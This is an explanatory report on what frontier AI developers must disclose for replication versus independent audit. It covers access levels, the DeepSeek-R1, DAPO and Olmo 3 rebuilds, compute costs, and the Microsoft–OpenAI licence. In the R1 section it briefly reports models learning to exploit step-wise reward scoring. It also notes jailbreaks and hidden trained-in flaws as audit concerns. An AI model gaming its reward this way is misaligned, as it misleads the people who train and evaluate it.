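# What must be shared for safe replication or independent audit of frontier AI systems

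## The parts of a frontier AI system, and what replication and audit each require

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that performs close to the best available, together with the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. The companies that build these systems publish some of what goes into them and keep the rest private. Other developers and researchers may want more so they can repeat the work and produce a comparable model. Auditors, and the customers, insurers and governments who rely on them, want to check whether a company's claims about its system are true. Material that serves one purpose can be useless for the other.

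The claim "this model refuses to help with weapons" may describe the software around a model as well as the model itself. On 1 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could give real help to a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model itself therefore has the ability to help, and at least part of the refusal that the public sees comes from the added safeguards.

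A user can check the claim only by asking, and no number of refusals can prove it, though one helpful answer would disprove it. The answers may also come from a different model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, the model's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

A rival developer can check an account of safety training by training a model the same way and testing whether it also refuses harmful requests. This requires the data and methods used to train the original model to refuse. An auditor can do without most of these, but needs access to the model with its safeguards on and off, evidence that the version tested is the one customers get, and the company's records of how often the safeguards failed and who may switch them off.

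### The parts

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a complete model release, for publishers. Brundage and colleagues list 37 sources of information for auditors, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. Eleven parts of a frontier AI system cover most of both lists.

- Architecture: the layout of the neural network, meaning its layers and how they connect. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare the untrained model to a skeleton.
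- Weights: the numbers that the model learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.
- Pretraining data: the large body of text and other material from which the model gets its language and general knowledge, including the choices about what to filter out and how to mix the rest.
- Post-training data and reward environments: example conversations, preferences between answers, and practice tasks with a scoring rule. These turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant, and they teach it to refuse.
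- Training code and settings: the programs that carry out the training, with the order of the stages and the many numerical choices. Code, settings and data choices together make up the training recipe.
- Serving software: the programs that run the finished model for users and decide which model answers which request.
- System prompt and safety filters: standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts, and separate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers.
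- Harness and tests: the test questions, the scoring, and the software around the model during a test, such as tools, memory and time limits.
- Logs and incident records: the traces of what the system did in training, testing and use, and of what went wrong.
- Internal documents: release checklists, board minutes, accounts of computing power, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe.
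- Staff: the people who know why the company chose as it did and how to make the recipe work. Nobody has written down all of what they know.

### Re-running, retraining and audit

The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible when a second team obtains it with the first team's materials, and replicable when the second team obtains it with materials it developed independently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts these definitions and finds that repeat studies of commercial language models fit neither, because the model may have changed since the original study and the original materials are often incomplete. For frontier systems, it is more useful to divide the work by task than by whose materials are used.

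Re-running means repeating a test on the same model to check the reported result. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the aim is a similar distribution of results. For models that generate text, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that researchers report the exact version, the prompt, the sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the answer), the software and the date of access. A repeat succeeds if its result falls within a margin set beforehand, such as two standard deviations from the reported mean. Brundage and colleagues mention that providers can disrupt a re-run by updating the model during an evaluation, or by substituting a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. The tester doesn't need the training data, or even the weights if the developer keeps the same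 version running. But if the original test used the wrong questions about weapons, re-running it will repeat the mistake.

Retraining means making a new model from the recipe to see whether it gains the same abilities. White and colleagues sort releases into classes that show how much more this requires than using or modifying a model. Their "Open Model" class, which includes the architecture, the final weights and light documentation, is enough for use and modification. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training and testing, which lets outsiders check the producer's claims. Only "Open Science" aims at end-to-end reproduction. It adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Whoever retrains the model also needs computing power, which a release can't include.

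A model retrained from a complete recipe will resemble the original but not behave identically. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that small models trained separately on the same data, with the same safety training, were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks (prompts that get round a refusal), although how often jailbreaks succeeded depended strongly on the model's data. Chance also affects later stages of training. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model trained with the same data and settings could end up with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. A laboratory could therefore match every published score of a frontier model and still not know whether the original is safe, because the copy may lack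 a weakness that the original has and does not include the original's filters.

An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims and practices against evidence. It examines the original system and the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, limited assurance, the auditor queries several versions of the model for a few weeks, can turn the safety classifiers on and off, and takes much of what the company says on trust. At moderate assurance, which takes months, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, reads its release decisions and incident records, and interviews staff about how it makes decisions in practice. Neither level gives the auditor the weights or the full training data, so an audit can succeed, at least up to moderate assurance, without giving anyone the means to rebuild the model.

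Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue that training data cannot show an auditor what a model has learned to do, because the same dataset can produce either a discriminatory hiring system or a fair one. The training procedure cannot show this either, and they judge that disclosing it would reveal more trade secrets than disclosing any other part. An auditor can learn how the system behaves only from the trained model. By the same reasoning, a dataset full of refusals does not prove that the model refuses, though it may help an auditor decide what to test.

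### Four kinds of access

Auditors describe what they received by how far they could see into the system. Brundage and colleagues define four kinds of access:

- Black-box access: the auditor sends inputs and analyses the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees part of the model's operation, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering), the probabilities of its possible next words, or some of its internal activity.
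- White-box access: the auditor sees all internal activity, the weights and the architecture.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor receives material from around the model, including training data, source code, documents and logs. This kind also covers special versions of the model and the ability to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further.

Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so a company may show its incident logs to an auditor who can only query the model, or give the weights to one who sees no logs. For the weapons claim, the most informative item is often a "helpful-only" model, a version with minimal safety mitigations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that the guardrails on a public product can hide what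 the model can do.

The vocabulary has not settled. Fine-tuning, which Brundage and colleagues put outside the box, counts as grey-box in *Expanding External Access* and as white-box in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Training data moves about as well. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it in white-box access, against the scheme above, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) typically leaves it out but counts the source code and the training procedure in. A reader who learns that an auditor had white-box access still has to ask what it consisted of. Nor is more access always worth its price: how much it helps depends on the audit question, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

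The table below shows whether each part is needed for each of the three tasks. "Needed" means the task fails without the part. The last column assumes an audit of the weapons claim at moderate assurance.

| Part | Re-running a test | Retraining the model | Auditing the weapons claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Irrelevant | Needed | Helpful |
| Weights | Needed (to query, not to hold) | Helpful (for comparison) | Needed (to query, not to hold) |
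| Pretraining data | Irrelevant | Needed | Helpful |
| Post-training data and reward environments | Irrelevant | Needed | Helpful |
| Training code and settings | Irrelevant | Needed | Helpful |
| Serving software | Needed (unchanged) | Helpful | Helpful |
| System prompt and safety filters | Needed (unchanged) | Irrelevant | Needed (on and off) |
| Harness and tests | Needed | Helpful | Helpful |
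| Logs and incident records | Helpful | Helpful | Needed |
| Internal documents | Irrelevant | Helpful | Needed |
| Staff | Irrelevant | Helpful | Needed |

No part is marked as needed for both retraining and audit, though some of the marks are open to dispute. An auditor who suspects that the company trained a hidden flaw into the model would say she needs the training data, but moderate assurance assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her. To catch most concealment, Brundage and colleagues move up to high assurance, which includes the training data and white-box access to all models. At that level, the retraining and audit columns begin to overlap. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the more general point that stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. Whether she could do so depends on how the company shares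 the parts with her.

### Three routes

Parts leave a developer by publication, by licence or under supervision.

Publishing a part makes it available to everyone for all three tasks, but nobody can take back a published model or monitor how people use it. Publication alone also doesn't establish what recipients are allowed to do with the part. White and colleagues recommend a software licence for code, a data licence for weights and datasets, and a Creative Commons licence for documents. They report that about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing them, have no licence.

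A licence is legal permission to use something. Someone who downloads a model's files may not have a licence to use them. A company's commercial partner may have a licence but lack the files, or have the files but not know how to remake them, as the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI will show. Such gaps are serious for a rebuilder but hardly matter to an auditor, who does not want to use the model commercially.

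Supervised access lets an outsider examine a part of the system while it stays with the developer. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, lists documentation, data, code and models among the things evaluators will sometimes need, subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. One way to provide these protections is to have evaluators work on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They could then read a training log or question an engineer without taking copies away. The evaluation organisation METR first tried this arrangement at Anthropic in March 2026.

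Evaluators who work on site still leave with what they remember. Charnock and colleagues concede that they may pose a greater risk to intellectual property than remote evaluators, because they are likely to come across sensitive material outside the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supervise evaluators, keep them physically apart from unrelated work, limit what they may take off the premises, and require them by contract to wait before joining a competitor.

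## DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3: rebuilding a model from what its developer published

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and its scores on mathematics and coding tests roughly matched those of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. OpenAI had not published the method behind o1. DeepSeek put R1's weights online under a permissive licence and described its method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Several teams then tried to rebuild the model from that paper. Their results show how closely people can reproduce a model from a published method without contact with its developers.

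The release contained the weights of R1, an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, and six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on data produced with R1. It did not contain the datasets or the training code, as Hugging Face noted in *Open-R1*, the announcement of its own attempt to rebuild the model. The January paper also left out many of the numerical settings. In White and colleagues' classification, the release comes closest to an "Open Model", which people can use and modify but not remake.

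The paper does give the order of the stages. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own pretrained model, and produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. This raised the score from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest for strong high-school students. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

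For R1, DeepSeek therefore first fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand readable examples of reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the combined set. It then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the same examination.

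DeepSeek also described two methods that failed. One was to reward each step of the reasoning separately. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and models learned to exploit the scoring. The other was a tree search like the one Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. This is harder with text, which offers far more possible continuations than a board game. Companies rarely publish failures like these, though knowing about them can save a rebuilder months.

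The paper is less useful for checking how R1 learned to refuse. An expanded version mentions 12,000 questions about harmlessness and a separate model that scored the answers, but DeepSeek has not released the questions. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, and DeepSeek states that it could have exceeded 70% without the safety training, which made it refuse some of the test questions. Anyone with the weights can count these refusals, but tracing them to particular training examples requires data that only DeepSeek has.

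### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program scores them. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known solution and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

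Training then changes the weights so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in an answer with a negative advantage become less likely. A larger advantage, positive or negative, has a stronger effect.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one were correct, its advantage would rise to about +2.65, so GRPO gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers are rare.

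If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Software usually avoids this by adding a tiny number to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The model then learns nothing from the eight answers, even though generating them used computing power.

An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second neural network, typically as large as the model being trained, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each answer with its group. The expanded paper compares the two algorithms on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one PPO setting at 0.95, the default in most public software, but nearly matched it when DeepSeek raised that setting to 1.0. A team that knew only that DeepSeek preferred GRPO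 might have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

### Hugging Face's re-run and partial rebuild

Hugging Face first downloaded DeepSeek's six smaller models and repeated four of the published tests, reporting the results in *Open R1* (2025). DeepSeek had stated in its January paper that it sampled between 4 and 64 answers per question, depending on the test, but had not given the number for each test, so Hugging Face had to choose its own. DeepSeek later published the numbers in the expanded paper, and Hugging Face's choice matched only for AIME.

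On three of the tests, the new scores fell within about two and a half points of DeepSeek's. The differences were larger on AIME, where the largest of the six models scored 63.0 in Hugging Face's run and 70.0 in DeepSeek's. Hugging Face described its results as within one to three standard deviations of the originals and thought the number of sampled answers probably explained the differences. If DeepSeek tested its smaller models as the expanded paper describes, that explanation doesn't fit AIME, because both teams sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 problems. With that many answers, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points in the difference between two runs. A seven-point gap more likely comes from the harness, such as the prompt or the software that ran the model. So even the easiest of the three tasks, re-running a test on weights that anyone can download,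 left a discrepancy that outsiders could not explain from the paper.

Hugging Face planned the rebuild in three steps. It would first recreate the smaller models by training on R1's answers, then recreate the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally take a base model through all the stages. It declared the first step complete on 26 May 2025. It had collected 350,000 verified solutions from R1 in mathematics, coding and science, and had used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model from the same starting point as DeepSeek's model of that size. In Hugging Face's own tests, the two models scored similarly except on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

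| Test | Hugging Face's rebuilt model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

DeepSeek had reported 55.5 on AIME for its own model, so whether the rebuilt one beats it depends on whose measurement one accepts.

This success is little evidence of whether the paper was complete, because R1 itself generated the training material. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, is possible only for someone who can query the finished model. The second step would have tested the paper, but it needed large new sets of problems to replace the ones DeepSeek had not released. Hugging Face's updates up to May 2025 did not report the second or third step as finished.

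Distillation was also more effective than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model both ways, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on solutions collected with R1. A developer who wants a capable small model therefore gains more from access to R1 than from knowing how DeepSeek made it, which is one reason companies guard their models' outputs, as a later section describes.

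### DAPO and the missing settings

In March 2025, a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong reported in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) that training Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO yielded only 30 points on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47 from the same base model. Other groups had had similar trouble, and the team suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details. The team then changed the algorithm in four ways, one of which took two forms, and measured the score after each addition.

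| Version | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| + Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning can count as wrong because it is long | 36 |
| + Raise the upper clip | Unlikely words can hardly become more likely | 38 |
| + Penalise excessive length gradually | A sudden penalty confuses the training signal | 41 |
| + Weight every token equally | Tokens in long answers count for too little | 42 |
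| + Replace groups that are all correct or all wrong | These groups teach the model nothing | 50 |

The last change produced the largest gain, and it addresses the vanishing signal in the group of eight correct answers. As the model improves, it answers more of its training questions correctly on every attempt, so fewer questions in each batch contribute to learning. The revised algorithm keeps drawing questions until it has filled the batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This takes more sampling, but the model needed fewer training steps, so total training time hardly changed. The team added this change after the others, and the gain of eight points might have been smaller or larger had they made it first.

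The clip limits how much one update can change a token's probability. At the usual setting of 0.2, the probability can grow by at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can then rise almost freely, whereas one with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012. The model soon settles on a few familiar ways of answering. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one unchanged, because loosening it would have let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

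Weighting tokens equally corrects a side effect of how plain GRPO averages. It averages first over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a token in an answer of 10,000 tokens has a hundredth of the influence of a token in an answer of 100. As a result, the model learns too little from good long solutions and gets too little correction for long stretches of gibberish. The team set the gradual length penalty to start at 16,384 tokens and rise until the limit of 20,480.

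The team also had to build about 17,000 training questions of its own. Its scoring program could misread answers that contained fractions or roots, so the team used a language model to rewrite the questions so that every answer was a whole number. For instance, a question with the answer 11 − 2√6 became one that asks for the sum of 11, 2 and 6, which is 19. A rebuilder would not have learned of this precaution from a description of GRPO.

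With all the changes, the model reached 50 points in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. These changes were enough to pass DeepSeek's score, but DeepSeek may have made different ones.

A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains many settings that were missing in January. The settings for the run that reached 47 points compare with the DAPO settings as follows.

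| Setting | DeepSeek | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers generated per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates per round | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Longest permitted answer, in tokens | 32,768 | 20,480 |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | Small, with a new reference every 400 steps | None |
| Upper clip | Not stated | 0.28 |
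| Training questions | Mathematics, coding, science | Mathematics |

DeepSeek let answers run 60% longer, so its model presumably hit the limit less often, and the first problem that the ByteDance team repaired would have done less damage. The clip setting may have helped too. DeepSeek does not state the value for this run, but in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself it used 10, which allows a token with a probability of 0.01 to rise to 0.11 in one update. If DeepSeek used a similar value for the smaller model, it had already avoided the problem that made the ByteDance team raise its own clip limit. If this explanation is right, much of the 17-point gap came from two numbers that DeepSeek could have included in one line of the January paper. Neither team has tested this, and the difference in training questions may matter as much.

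The expanded paper also gives rebuilders the size of each set of reinforcement learning questions, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, and explains how DeepSeek wrote test cases for programming problems. It reprints several of the prompts DeepSeek used to create data. It also reports that during one run a model's reward for helpfulness kept rising while its programming ability fell, so a team that watched only the reward would have thought training was going well. The full datasets are still missing, and some instructions are imprecise. For example, the main text says DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base for two passes through the data, while the appendix says two to three.

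### What Olmo 3 lets outsiders check

The ByteDance team published its code and its questions, so anyone with enough chips can repeat its reinforcement learning. But Alibaba has not published the text on which it pretrained the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the AIME 2024 problems and their solutions. Alibaba released the model in September 2024, seven months after the problems became public, so the text could have included them. If it did, some of the improvement from 30 to 50 could be better recall of pretraining text.

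DeepSeek describes how it tried to keep test questions out of its training data. It says it removed any passage that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It admits that this method misses paraphrases and that results on tests released before 2024 may be affected. Outsiders cannot currently verify the claim, because they can neither repeat the search nor try a better one.

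Olmo 3 removes this obstacle. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released it in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. In December it released Olmo 3.1, for which it trained the larger model further. Ai2 published the weights, the pretraining text, the data for every later stage, the training and testing code, and intermediate checkpoints. This is close to what White and colleagues call "Open Science".

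Anyone who has the training text can search it for the test questions. If they distrust the ten-word rule, they can look for shorter matches, or for questions with only the names and numbers changed. Someone who has only the weights must rely on indirect signs, such as the model correctly completing a test question from its first half. These signs can raise suspicion, but a model may have seen a question in training and show none of them.

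Outsiders can also trace an answer to its possible sources. Ai2's tool OlmoTrace searches the training data for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer. If the model states a false date, for example, the tool may turn up a web page with the same mistake. A match proves that the model trained on those words, but not that they caused the answer, since the same fact may appear in thousands of other places in different wording.

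Outsiders can check claims about filtering in the same way. If a developer says it removed instructions for making pathogens from its pretraining text, anyone who has the text can search for them. Testing the model can also reveal whether it knows such things, but a model may fail a test because the questions were poor or because later training taught it to refuse. The checkpoints help show when an ability appeared. An outsider can give the same test to a series of them and see whether the score rose during pretraining or only after the developer added a particular set of examples.

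Ai2 used its openness to address the problem with Qwen. One version of Olmo 3, called RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did. Researchers studying how this training improves reasoning can use it to check how much of the material the base model had already seen.

Olmo 3 is a good model for its size, even though its developer published everything. *Olmo 3* (2025) ranks the larger base model first among fully open models of its size. That model also beat Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters. In mathematics and programming, it led the other fully open models of its size by more than ten points and came within a few points of strong open-weight models, whose developers keep their data private. But all of these models are far smaller than a frontier system, and no company has published a frontier system's complete training data.

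### What retraining costs

Somebody who had the full recipe for a frontier model would still need the computers. A common estimate of the arithmetic involved in pretraining is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

During training, each token passes through the network once, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. R1 started from DeepSeek's V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

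DeepSeek used H800 chips for R1. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, pretraining would take about 2.3 million chip-hours. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes in *DeepSeek-R1*, it would cost $4.6 million. Pretraining would take about six months on the 512 chips that DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning.

The stages that turned V3-Base into R1-Zero and R1 were much cheaper. DeepSeek puts them at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. Teams that start from a downloaded base model, as Hugging Face and ByteDance did, therefore repeat only a small part of the work. DeepSeek's total excludes salaries and the hours it spent first trying the method on a smaller model with different chips.

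More organisations could afford to rebuild Olmo 3. Its larger model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on somewhat less than six trillion tokens, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the figure for V3-Base. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is 150 times the figure for V3-Base and would cost around $700 million at the same rental price and speed. The comparison is rough because the Grok 4 estimate includes a large amount of reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out.

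Only a few companies and governments can retrain a model at this scale, and most of them are the developer's competitors. Searching the training text costs much less, and a university group could do it. If a frontier developer published its data and code, the recipe would therefore mainly help rivals, while the data would also help people who want to check the model but cannot rebuild it. The developer could allow such checks without helping rivals by letting an auditor search the text on its premises.

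### Why the copy differs from the original

Even with identical data, code and settings, a retrained model will not have the same weights. Pretraining starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order. A second team can copy both if the first recorded them, but the chips also introduce small differences. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may vary when thousands of chips share the work.

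Reinforcement learning magnifies such differences because the model produces its own training material. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, the chance that all eight answers in a group are wrong is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the model then learns nothing from the question. In another run with the same settings, exactly one answer may be right and receive an advantage of +2.65. The two models now have slightly different weights, and each uses its own to write its next answers. Yu and colleagues observed that small changes in data or settings can grow into substantial differences in the outcome over many rounds. They recommend tracking answer length, reward and the variety of the model's word choices throughout the run, because the final score comes too late to show what went wrong.

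A safety audit has to examine the original model because, as Chang and colleagues found, a copy may be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

### Does open-source AI require the data?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires an open-source AI system to come with its weights, its code and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must explain where the data came from and how it selected and processed them, and must list the data that others can obtain, free or for a fee, but it need not share the data themselves.

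In January 2025, one participant in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, judged that R1 did not meet the definition. The definition requires code that fully specifies how the developer filtered the data and trained the model, and DeepSeek had released neither that code nor the data information. The expanded paper has since filled in part of the description, but it does not supply the code. The DAPO experiment also offers a practical test of the definition's wording. A skilled team that followed the January paper reached 30 points, compared with DeepSeek's 47, and had to find its own remedies, which suggests that the paper was not detailed enough.

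Critics say the definition requires too little. Open-source software gives people the right to study and change a program's source code, and these critics regard training data as part of a model's source. Without the data, users can adjust the finished model, but they cannot remove a faulty document and retrain, or find out whether the data contained something the developer failed to mention.

The Initiative replies that many developers have no right to share their data. Medical records are private, and the law on copying texts for training differs from country to country. If the definition required all the data, only models trained on freely redistributable material would qualify as open source, so a hospital could not release an open-source model trained on its patients' scans. A good description of the data lets others gather comparable data and build an equivalent system.

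Olmo 3 weakens the reply a little, since Ai2 published the data behind a competitive model. But a company that trains on licensed books or its customers' conversations could not do the same. The reply is more convincing for retraining than for audit. Comparable data is often enough to rebuild a model, and the ByteDance team used its own 17,000 questions. An auditor who wants to know whether the original training text included a certain test question or a recipe for a toxin needs that text, or someone she trusts who is allowed to search it.

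## The Microsoft and OpenAI contract: a licence compared with know-how

The teams that tried to rebuild R1 had its weights and a permissive licence, but no contact with DeepSeek. Microsoft, by contrast, has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied the supercomputers OpenAI used, and obtained rights to OpenAI's finished models and, for a limited time, to the secret methods behind them. Even so, people at both companies have disagreed about whether Microsoft could make such models itself. The disagreement is about know-how, the practical ability to make a method work, part of which nobody writes down.

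The full contract is not public. Outsiders know its terms from the companies' announcements, press reports, and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies, which went to trial in spring 2026.

### The terms of 2025 and 2026

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 28 October 2025) gives the main terms of a new agreement, which separates "research IP" from the rest of OpenAI's intellectual property. Research IP means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, and it includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use.

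| Class of rights | What it covers | When Microsoft's rights end |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | OpenAI's models and products, except consumer hardware | After 2032 |
| Research IP | Confidential development methods; internal and research models | After 2030, or earlier if experts confirm AGI |
| Items left out of research IP | Architecture, weights, inference code (which runs a finished model), fine-tuning code, data-centre technology | No separate date |

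Microsoft can hardly use a model without its weights, so its rights to the third class presumably last at least as long as its rights to the models. The announcement mentions neither training data nor pretraining code. The code would probably count as a confidential method, but the data might not.

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to the programmer Simon Willison, an earlier version of the partnership had tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion. From October 2025, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A confirmed declaration would have ended Microsoft's access to the methods but not to the models. A joint statement that Microsoft (2026) published in February left this process unchanged.

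The companies amended the agreement two months later. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, which Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April. The announcement does not mention research IP. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the companies removed the AGI clause and that OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of frontier research IP, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products. There is no public information on whether Microsoft may keep using methods it had already received, or until when.

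### What Microsoft can do with each class

Microsoft can use the weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code to run a model in its own data centres, adapt the software to its own chips and train the model further on, for example, a bank's documents. If OpenAI closed, Microsoft could keep the service going. Microsoft has more rights than an ordinary customer, who can send questions to a model but never gets a copy of it.

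The weights and fine-tuning code would not enable Microsoft to build the next model. Fine-tuning code adjusts weights that already exist. It does not show how OpenAI chose the pretraining text, which experiments failed, or in what order it ran the training stages. If the contract allows it, Microsoft could train a smaller model on the larger one's answers, as Hugging Face did with R1, but it would still need to learn how to build the next model from another source.

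Research IP alone would give Microsoft methods but no finished model to sell, and it would need data, chips and months of training to produce one. The October terms also capped the computing power of any model Microsoft developed using OpenAI's IP in pursuit of AGI before AGI was declared, though the cap was far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The two classes also differ when the rights expire. A company can delete weights, but its engineers cannot forget a method they have understood, so after the research rights end, Microsoft may know how to do something that it no longer has permission to do. The value of that knowledge depends on how quickly methods become outdated. Semafor's *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) suggests that OpenAI had little to fear from Microsoft seeing its technology,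 because whatever Microsoft saw would soon be obsolete.

### Patents, copyright, trade secrets and technical assistance

Companies use several legal tools to transfer technology, and often combine them in one contract.

| Tool | What the owner provides | What the recipient may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Patent licence | Permission to use an invention whose description is already public | Practical details that the patent omits |
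| Copyright licence | Permission to copy, change or distribute particular code, text or other works | The files themselves, and the reasons behind them |
| Trade-secret licence | Permission to use confidential information, usually with a duty to keep it secret | The skill to apply it, or even the documents if the owner delays |
| Technical assistance agreement | Training, visits and answers from the owner's staff | Permission to use what they teach, unless a licence comes with it |

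An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it work. US law also requires the inventor to disclose the best way they know of doing so, but since 2011 courts have not been able to cancel a patent for omitting it. Copyright protects the wording of a paper or program but not the method it describes, so DeepSeek's copyright in its paper gives it no control over who uses GRPO. The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, since a machine computed them.

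A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The legal protection lasts as long as the secrecy does, but it does not stop others from discovering the same information independently. If DeepSeek had treated its clip setting as a trade secret, the ByteDance team could still have lawfully found the same value by experiment. OpenAI's research IP appears to consist mostly of trade secrets. Anyone can read a patent, but a licence to trade secrets is of little use until OpenAI hands over the information.

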